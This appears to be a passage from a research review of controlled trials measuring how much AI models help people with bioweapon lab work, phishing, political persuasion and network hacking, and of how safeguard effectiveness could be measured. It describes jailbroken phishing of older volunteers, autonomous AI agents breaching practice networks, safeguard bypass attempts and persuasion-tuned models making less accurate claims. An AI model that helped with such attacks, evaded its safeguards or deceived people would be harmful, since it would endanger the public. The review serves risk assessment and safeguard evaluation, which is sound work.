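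The guidelines recommend naming the design, the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Described this way, the study by Hong and colleagues is a randomised trial of how access to mid-2025 AI models, compared with access to the internet alone, affected novices' completion of a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. This description is clumsier than "uplift study", but it makes clear that the result does not cover trained biologists or models released since.

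## What have controlled studies of weapons misuse found?

Most early controlled studies asked people to plan an attack on paper. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the American research organisation RAND, compared teams that planned a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a chatbot. According to Gupta and colleagues, there were 15 teams, and the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). With so few teams, only a very large effect could have reached significance. OpenAI also published a study that year, and Hong and colleagues class both as relying on text-based tasks.

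Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's teams used models from summer 2023, and a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Four later studies went further, and two of them included laboratory work.

| Study | Participants | AI | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience | OpenAI's o1 | Make bacteria produce a harmless protein | Completed experiment |
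| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Completion of three core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several mid-2025 models | Biology questions and coding tasks on a computer | Accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no relevant training | One unreleased model | Plan an attack with one of four types of weapon | Experts' grades |

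In all four, the comparison group could use the internet but no AI.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues report. Its three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that companies add to block dangerous requests), so these can't explain the result.

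Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would succeed. The result surprised most of them and led several to lower their estimates of the risk, according to a commentary by a member of the trial's team, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their surprise was reasonable, because only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which means the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, well short of 27%. But their forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the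 success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. The trial therefore showed that they had overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but not that they were wrong about how much AI helps.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

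Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined results from all five tasks in the trial (the core three, a pipetting test and a measurement task). The model uses results from tasks with many successes to help estimate the effect on tasks with few. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate is more useful than the primary result, which depends on nine successes, but it is less trustworthy in one respect, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

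They also divided the four tasks after the pipetting test into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because people must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to stay ahead for the next few steps. Using a second statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

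Getting further without finishing could still matter, because the trial stopped after eight weeks and an attacker could carry on. If the people with AI were closer to success when it ended, a longer trial might have found a larger difference in completion. But they might also have been stuck at a step where the models couldn't help.

Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, but this comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

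The trial is evidence against a strong claim that people were making in 2025, that because a chatbot outscored virologists on a test, it could turn an ordinary person into a competent laboratory worker within weeks. The 5.2% is not an estimate of a novice's chance of building a biological weapon, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

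### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The result may be due to laboratory work depending on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. If so, better models would change little, because people would still lack that practice. Another possible explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case the result will soon be out of date.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks by RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. The analysis concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded. It looked as though the other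 44 had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Based on what participants used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had chosen the wrong materials and another 4 the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. The recount also concerns the people with AI, so it explains what held them back but doesn't give a new estimate of uplift. Still, the recount considerably weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that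 2026 models no longer make several of the same consequential mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

The cell-growing task supports the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and maintains that models can already guide motivated users to develop such weapons. Neither paper is a controlled study. The trial gives some support to Jia and colleagues' point about basic skills, but Brent and McKelvey have to explain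 why 73 of 77 people with several leading models and free use of a laboratory did not complete even the harmless version.

The pilot at Los Alamos is too small to show whether AI helped. Three of the five people with AI completed the three-day experiment at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, though its account of the attempts adds up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift, which is fair, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

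### Answering questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in tasks done entirely on a computer. They set eight groups of biology tasks relevant to weapons risk, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. They report this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts scored higher on a general molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison shows that a novice with a chatbot can answer some questions that a specialist would get wrong in half an hour. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the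 comparison does not show how well they would do with the same chatbot.

In one long design exercise, people with AI scored 53.4%, no better than the 58.2% scored by people without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because everyone had been given the key published paper. If they are right, AI helped elsewhere partly by finding the right source, and that help would be worth less to an attacker who already had that source. The exercise is weak evidence for this, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

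The study is less solid than its narrow interval suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Another 47 people with technical training did the coding tasks, and most did only one. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online in full. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 10.4% to 41.3%, but the size of the effect could easily differ with another ten people.

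In a second finding that has attracted attention, 89.6% of participants with AI gave "no indication of difficulty" with the models' safeguards in what they wrote. Some may have run into refusals without mentioning them, so the figure doesn't show that all of them had little difficulty.

### Amazon's study of four types of weapon

Of the four studies, only Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon covers more than biology. Between 120 and 139 people worked on each type of weapon, and 67 experts graded their plans. AI met the study's criterion for material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. The study found no material uplift for biological or nuclear weapons. For chemical weapons, AI helped people improve the operational parts of an existing plan, such as avoiding detection, but not the science, and the gain did not meet the criterion.

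The experts also judged that 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans contained instruction as good as a specialist teacher's, compared with 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological plans. Chemical plans scored highest on this measure but did not meet the test for uplift. Good instruction may have added little because people could write comparable plans with a search engine, or the study's strict rule for declaring uplift may have missed a real benefit.

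For the radiological plans written or revised with AI, the experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 23%, and of causing mass casualties at 21%. For biological plans, the figures were 7% and 2.6%. Each figure is the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from specialists in terrorism and security. Nobody carried out any of the plans or tried to obtain the materials, and the participants didn't have to keep their nerve, evade the police or spend their own money. The 21% therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that a person with this model could kill or injure a hundred people. The figures also describe plans made with AI, so on their own they don't show what the AI added.

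Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found, updated its content filters and tested again. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no numbers for the retest. A model whose benefit fell from 12% of the grading scale to 9% would no longer exceed the 10% threshold, despite keeping three quarters of its benefit. A model whose benefit had not changed would also pass if the retest had too few participants for the difference to reach significance. The retest may well have been large and the improvement real, but readers need the effect sizes and the number of participants to know.

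### Why the results differ

The computer study and the laboratory trial appear to conflict, and their results are easier to compare on the same scale. At a starting accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. Hong and colleagues' interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The intervals overlap slightly, so the statistics don't quite exclude a common effect of around 2.5, but it is much more likely that the effects differ.

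The two studies set different tasks, but both took place in 2025 and used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models can't be the main reason the results differed. When the task is a written question, a user who gets a correct answer from a chatbot has little left to do, whereas in a laboratory the user has to recognise good advice, act on it and notice when something has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, draws the same distinction between digital analysis and physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies.

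If AI helps people plan an attack but leaves the laboratory work as hard as before, the added danger depends on who can do the laboratory work. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Without AI, 200 of them can write an adequate plan, and with AI 800 can. Only 50 have the practical skill to carry one out. If practical skill is unrelated to planning ability, AI quadruples the number of people who can do both, from 10 to 40. But if the 50 skilled people are all among the 200 who could plan unaided, the number who can do both stays at 50.

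Real life is presumably somewhere in between, but none of these studies measured where. Studies that test only planning therefore can't be dismissed on the ground that laboratory work is the real obstacle. Their results also can't be multiplied by the number of would-be attackers to produce a forecast.

Companies also draw different conclusions because they require different evidence. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials like this showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on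 Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models that made no significant difference in the Active Site laboratory.

Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Amazon's criterion requires positive proof of uplift. One company may therefore report "no material uplift" and another "cannot rule out uplift" from the same evidence. Suppose a trial estimates that AI doubles success, with an interval from 0.8 to 5. A rule like Amazon's would find no material uplift because the result is not statistically significant, while Anthropic's standard would treat the trial as a reason for protection because a fivefold effect remains possible.

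### Newer models

All the AI systems in the Active Site trial were more than a year old by late 2026. According to METR's commentary, four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. The commentary proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

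Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of that kind of model. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used a version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

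Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that, because every participant used AI. It compares two models, which is relevant to whether releasing Beam would increase the risk when Kimi K3 is already available. Even that comparison is weak with so few people. If a model turned one novice in ten into a competent planner, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time. The person who scored 56 might have been unusually able, or might be one of the rare novices whom a model makes competent.

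Beam's low scores also don't show that it lacks the knowledge. It scored 61% on a newer version of the dangerous-pathogens test, the highest of 13 open models, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts. In a separate test, it refused 62.9% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm. Its users may have failed because they asked poor questions or because the model declined to answer. The reason matters for an open model, since people who have the weights can try to train the refusals away. Reflection AI reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

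Companies with stronger models have become more worried, and their concern has shifted to experts and well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, does not cross its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. SecureBio tested OpenAI models from 2026 and also singled out their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning.

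None of the four later studies in the table tested experts, so the controlled evidence covers novices and not people like the researcher in Anthropic's bird flu case, who already had the training. The most serious current claims about biological uplift therefore rest on benchmarks, red-teaming and specialists' judgment. METR's commentary calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now, but warns that they will be hard to run because teams of experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

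Benchmarks can't replace a new laboratory trial. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Among the tasks that still do, recent gains are concentrated in difficult ones that may matter for real-world risk. This is a reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift than the old one, but benchmark scores can't be used to predict how much more. The models of 2025 had already outscored experts on tests before they failed to make a significant difference in the laboratory.

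A larger effect in the laboratory would not necessarily increase attacks in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it makes sense that the likelihood would rise less than the uplift, because novices with laboratory access are only one possible source of such an outbreak and most of them have no wish to cause one.

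The Active Site trial's estimate of a 1.4-fold effect and its upper limit of 2.62 apply to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training. Given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about the advice, neither number is a reliable ceiling for the models of late 2026. The results for people without AI will stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what a novice could do with the internet and a laboratory, and the trial measured a success rate of 6.6%. If a future study finds that, say, 25% of people succeed with a new model, researchers can compare the two figures, provided the study uses the same tasks and again includes a group without AI to check that the baseline hasn't changed.

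## What have experiments on hacking, fraud and persuasion found?

Studies of weapons misuse have to stop well short of harm, at a written plan or a harmless virus. Researchers who study fraud, persuasion and hacking can get closer. They can send people fake scam emails and count who clicks, because the link can lead to a page that explains the experiment. They can measure whether someone's opinion has changed and then correct any false claims. They can also build a test network and let an attacker break into it. These experiments measure real behaviour, but they don't show whether a click would lead to theft or how a breach would affect victims.

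### Phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to receive one of four kinds of phishing email. The click rate was 12% for an adapted spam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

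The 54% rate for AI emails is 4.5 times the 12% rate for spam, but spam is a weak baseline for a fraudster who can write well. There was no measurable difference between AI and the human experts, though with about 25 people per group, the 95% interval runs from AI doing roughly 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The AI also tailored each email to its recipient, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group, so authorship wasn't the only difference between the emails.

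In 2025, two of the same researchers and Reuters journalists tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", though the link led only to a page about the study. Nobody received an email written by a person, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not whether it works better than phishing written by people.

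In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger experiment, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university during its phishing awareness training. They report that AI-written personalised emails almost tripled the click rate, from under 4% for generic emails to 10%.

That comparison is unfair because only employees with information about them online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to about 600 randomly chosen employees who had information online, which allows a fairer comparison.

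| Email | Click rate, employees with online information | Click rate, employees without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a person | 24.2% | Not sent |
| Personalised, written by AI | 10.4% | Not sent |
| Generic, written by AI | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The 6.8% and 4.9% are averages over three subgroups, and all the rates are shares of the emails delivered. Employees who had information about them online clicked the personalised AI emails about 1.5 times as often as the generic AI email (95% interval about 1 to 2.4), and about 2.1 times as often as the generic email written by a person. Even these ratios don't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the topics also differed. The generic emails were a password warning and a staff survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and similar academic topics.

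The rates may not apply to other workplaces. The university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks. It also set its spam filter to let the emails through, though in a separate check the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

The human author's personalised emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but each took seven minutes, or about 29 minutes per click. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, that is nearly $15 per click. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly $0.30 per click. A fraudster who switched from careful human writing to AI would therefore have a lower success rate but would get about 50 times as many clicks for the same money. The models ran on the researchers' own hardware and were weaker than the best commercial ones, so newer models may narrow the gap in success rates.

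### From a click to a loss

After clicking, a victim usually has to enter a password, approve a payment or open a file. The attacker then has to get past any second login check, find something worth stealing and move the money before a bank stops it. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

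*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) studied roughly 9,000 employees of an American university and found that about 10% entered their login details. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) instead asked people how they judged AI-written phishing emails and what they would do about them, and it distinguishes those answers from real clicks.

Losses rise by the same ratio as clicks only if the extra people who click are as likely as the others to go along with the rest of the scam. Suppose a generic email gets 40 clicks from 1,000 people, and half of those who click enter a password. An AI-written email sent to the same number of people gets 100 clicks, but only 30% of those who click enter a password, because the extra clickers are more wary. Clicks rise 2.5-fold, while stolen passwords rise 1.5-fold, from 20 to 30. Losses could also rise more than clicks if a chatbot kept talking to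 each person who clicked.

### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments, three studies with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation with a model moved people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The estimated effect of the most persuasive combination of methods was about 16 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained. Training and instructing the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring arguments to the individual did, but it also made their claims less accurate.

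*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), reports experiments that randomly assigned voters in real elections to talk to a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. The researchers note that these effects are bigger than those usually found for video advertisements.

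A 10-point change on such a scale does not mean that 10% of people would vote differently. Changing someone's opinion is also not necessarily harmful, since persuading voters is a normal part of politics. The harm from misuse would come from deception, such as false claims or a hidden sponsor. The experiments also did not compare the models with skilled human campaigners, so they don't measure what a propagandist would gain by replacing people with AI.

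The participants had agreed to take part and were given a conversation, but a propagandist must first get people to start one. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people, a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, and 40% of that shift remains after a month. If 1% of the people reached have the conversation, average opinion across the million will have moved by 0.04 points after that month. If half of them do, it will have moved by 2 points. Getting people's attention is a serious obstacle for operations like the French agency's fake news sites, which drew little response from real readers. It is a much smaller obstacle for anyone who can slant a chatbot that millions of people already consult.

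### AI hacking on its own

The simplest hacking tests measure an AI agent's capability by having it try to break into a practice network with little or no human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, uses two such networks, a simulated company and a simulated industrial plant. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on the company in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on the plant in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed the plant attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two.

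The results also depend on how much computing power the testers give the model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose with computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails a test may therefore succeed if given more computing power.

Nobody defended AISI's networks, and the agents started with access that a real attacker would have to gain first. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting, a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The study's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws and finished ahead of all but one of the ten professional security testers it competed with. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison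 Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) adds that such agents cost a fraction of what the professionals did. The comparison provides a strong human baseline, but finding flaws in a network with its owner's permission is easier than exploiting them without being caught.

### People with and without AI

Few published hacking experiments randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Two appeared in 2026, with apparently conflicting results.

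AISI commissioned the larger experiment from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems, half of them using AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants.

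The trial was too small to measure the 18-point gain well, though a gain that size would matter if it were real. Each group had about 78 people before the researchers divided them by skill, and reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 130 per group. The two harder attacks provide even less evidence about uplift, because almost nobody completed them with or without AI. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, but AI may have changed which novices finished. The models' safeguards also affected the result, since the models refused requests from half of the participants with AI.

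*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent greatly helped people attack a practice network. The study paired 40 people with similar experience of security testing and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network. All 40 got into its outer part, but only 3 of the 20 people without AI found a security problem on the internal machines, compared with 13 of the 20 with AI. The ratio is 4.3, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 13 if the pairing is ignored. The median number of valid findings was 14 with AI and 2 without, although the highest individual score went to someone without AI.

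The trials differ in several ways that could explain their different results. RAND's participants used AI mainly as a chatbot, while Yu and colleagues provided an agent that could run commands itself, and chose a model that rarely refused requests. RAND counted only completed attacks, whereas Yu and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, which makes an effect easier to detect. Yu and colleagues' participants were experienced enough to get into the network unaided, so the result is weak evidence about how much AI helps complete beginners.

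Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent without a person. It produced 22 findings, more than the average participant in either group, but didn't get into any of the internal machines. They take this as a sign that people and AI can get further together than either could alone. The people with AI clearly did better than the people without it, but the agent ran alone only once. Even if it had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal machines as the people using it, it would still fail in 35% of runs.

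Other studies can't fill the gap. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with AI and less skilled teams did worse, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's estimates. If teams chose whether to use AI, the difference may reflect which teams chose it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one student, who was also one of the two researchers. It helps show how a beginner learns to work with an agent, but uplift can't be estimated from one person.

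### AI attackers against AI defenders

Real networks usually have defenders, so some researchers set one AI against another. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes. Each side defended one machine and attacked an identical one, for a total of 46 attacks and 46 defences. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. But defenders fixed a flaw and kept the machine's services running throughout in only 23.9% of cases, and did so without any intrusion in 15.2%.

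The researchers conclude that the defenders' advantage disappears under the stricter definitions, and that the results challenge claims that AI favours attackers. But there were too few matches to show that the two sides are equal. Attackers failed to get into almost 72% of the machines, but most of these are not among the 15.2% counted as successful defences, because the defender had fixed nothing or had disrupted a service. The 28.3% measures how often attacks succeeded.

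*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of 20 experiments with a stronger attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers won all ten contests on a simulated business network and none of the ten on a simulated military one, whichever of two models was defending. This suggests that network design matters more than the defending model, but the experiments used only two networks, which differed in many ways.

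It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed. In earlier work by the same company, Alias Robotics, an attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over a business network completely and about 48 hours to take over a military one. The new contests lasted about six hours, so attackers on the military network might have failed even without a defender. The researchers reply that the attackers had run out of ideas well before the end. Running attacks of the same length on the same networks without a defender would settle the question. Alias Robotics also develops the agents and one of the defending models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

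### What to compare when AI does most of the work

RAND's follow-up made its human trial look dated within a month. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required almost no knowledge of hacking. Participants in the original trial had eight hours, and nearly all failed the harder challenges even with AI.

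The follow-up changed both the model and the way of using it, so it can't show which mattered more. In at least one case, a model built on progress that another model had made on the same system, which made the attempt easier than starting from scratch. The researchers also ran the agent themselves. Their conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is plausible, but they did not test it on novices.

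If an agent can complete the attack by itself, the user's skill hardly affects the result, and a human trial mostly measures whether people can start the agent and leave it alone. In that case, it is more useful to compare the agent with other ways an attacker could do the same job, such as hiring a skilled hacker, running conventional automated tools or using last year's model.

Success rates are not enough for this comparison. For a fixed budget,

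expected breaches = budget ÷ cost per attempt × chance of success.

In an invented example, a criminal has $50,000 to spend. A skilled hacker charges $5,000 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so the money buys 10 attempts and gives 6 breaches. An AI agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, so the same money buys 500 attempts and gives 150 breaches, 25 times as many. The agent's total would be lower if the criminal ran out of suitable targets, or if defenders noticed the first attacks and warned everyone else.

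| What to measure | Compared with | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per breach, including failed attempts | Hired hackers and conventional tools | Sperisen and colleagues: under $20 for all the challenges, but with no defenders |
| Time to a breach | Skilled people attacking the same network | Sperisen and colleagues: under an hour per challenge |
| Networks breached per month | The same attacker with the same budget and older tools | None from these experiments |
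| Human help needed | A team attacking without AI | Yu and colleagues: about 57 interventions per person in eight hours |

The last row is a reason to keep running human trials for now. Participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues intervened about seven times an hour, often to choose the next target or method, and they used a cheaper model on a more open-ended task than RAND's. Outside an experiment, people still have to pick victims, collect the money and avoid arrest. A trial could concentrate on those parts of the crime by starting both groups with the same access to a test network, already gained by an AI agent, and then giving only one group AI help.

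## What would show that a safeguard on an AI model works?

A safeguard is a measure that an AI provider applies to its model or service, such as training the model to refuse, running a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, or banning an account. Providers can easily count refusals and bans, but these counts don't show that the safeguards prevented harm. Researchers could judge a safeguard by any of five endpoints, listed from weakest to strongest.

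| Endpoint | Example of a good result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on test prompts | The model refuses 99% of a list of dangerous requests | Whether someone who keeps trying gets an answer |
| Time and skill needed to defeat the safeguard | Most skilled testers give up after 40 hours | Whether the answer would have helped anyone |
| Uplift remaining with the safeguard on | People with the protected model do little better than people without AI | Whether blocked people use something else |
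| Displacement | Few blocked people find an equally good model | Whether any of them would have gone on to do harm |
| Harm prevented | Fewer victims or smaller losses | Whether the result holds for later models |

Refusal rates are a weak measure because an attacker can ask again. If 1% of dangerous requests got through at random, someone who made 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be much lower, or higher if the person learns from each refusal.

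A list of openly dangerous requests also leaves out misuse made up of innocent-looking tasks. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for customers who were probably military. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches. Each looked mundane, so a model could refuse every prompt on a weapons test and still help this buyer.

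The time testers take to defeat a safeguard is more informative, provided researchers count the testers who fail. Suppose three of ten testers get past a safeguard, after 5, 10 and 15 hours, and the other seven give up after 40 hours. The three successful testers took 10 hours on average, but the median for all ten is more than 40 hours. The figure can also go out of date quickly, because if the first person to defeat a safeguard publishes the method, the next may need only minutes.

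### A trial with three groups

To measure how much uplift a safeguard removes, researchers can randomly assign people to three groups and give them all the same task. One group has no AI, another has a model with its safeguards switched off, and the third has the same model with its safeguards on. The third group should be allowed to try to bypass the safeguards, with as much time and incentive as a real attacker might have.

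In an invented example, 10% of people succeed without AI, 30% with the unprotected model and 14% with the protected one. The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points and the protected one adds 4, so the safeguard removes 16 of the 20 points of uplift. In general,

share of uplift removed = (unprotected − protected) ÷ (unprotected − no AI),

which is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%.

All three groups are necessary. If researchers compared only the protected model with no AI, they would find a small difference but couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked or the model was never much help. If they compared only the two versions of the model, they would see success fall from 30% to 14% but wouldn't know how much uplift was left. It would be zero if 14% of people could succeed without AI, and 14 points if nobody could.

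Some of the trials already described had two of the three groups. Hong and colleagues compared no AI with unprotected models, and the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues compared no AI with models that still refused some requests. Amazon tested a model before and after strengthening its protections, but published no numbers for the second test.

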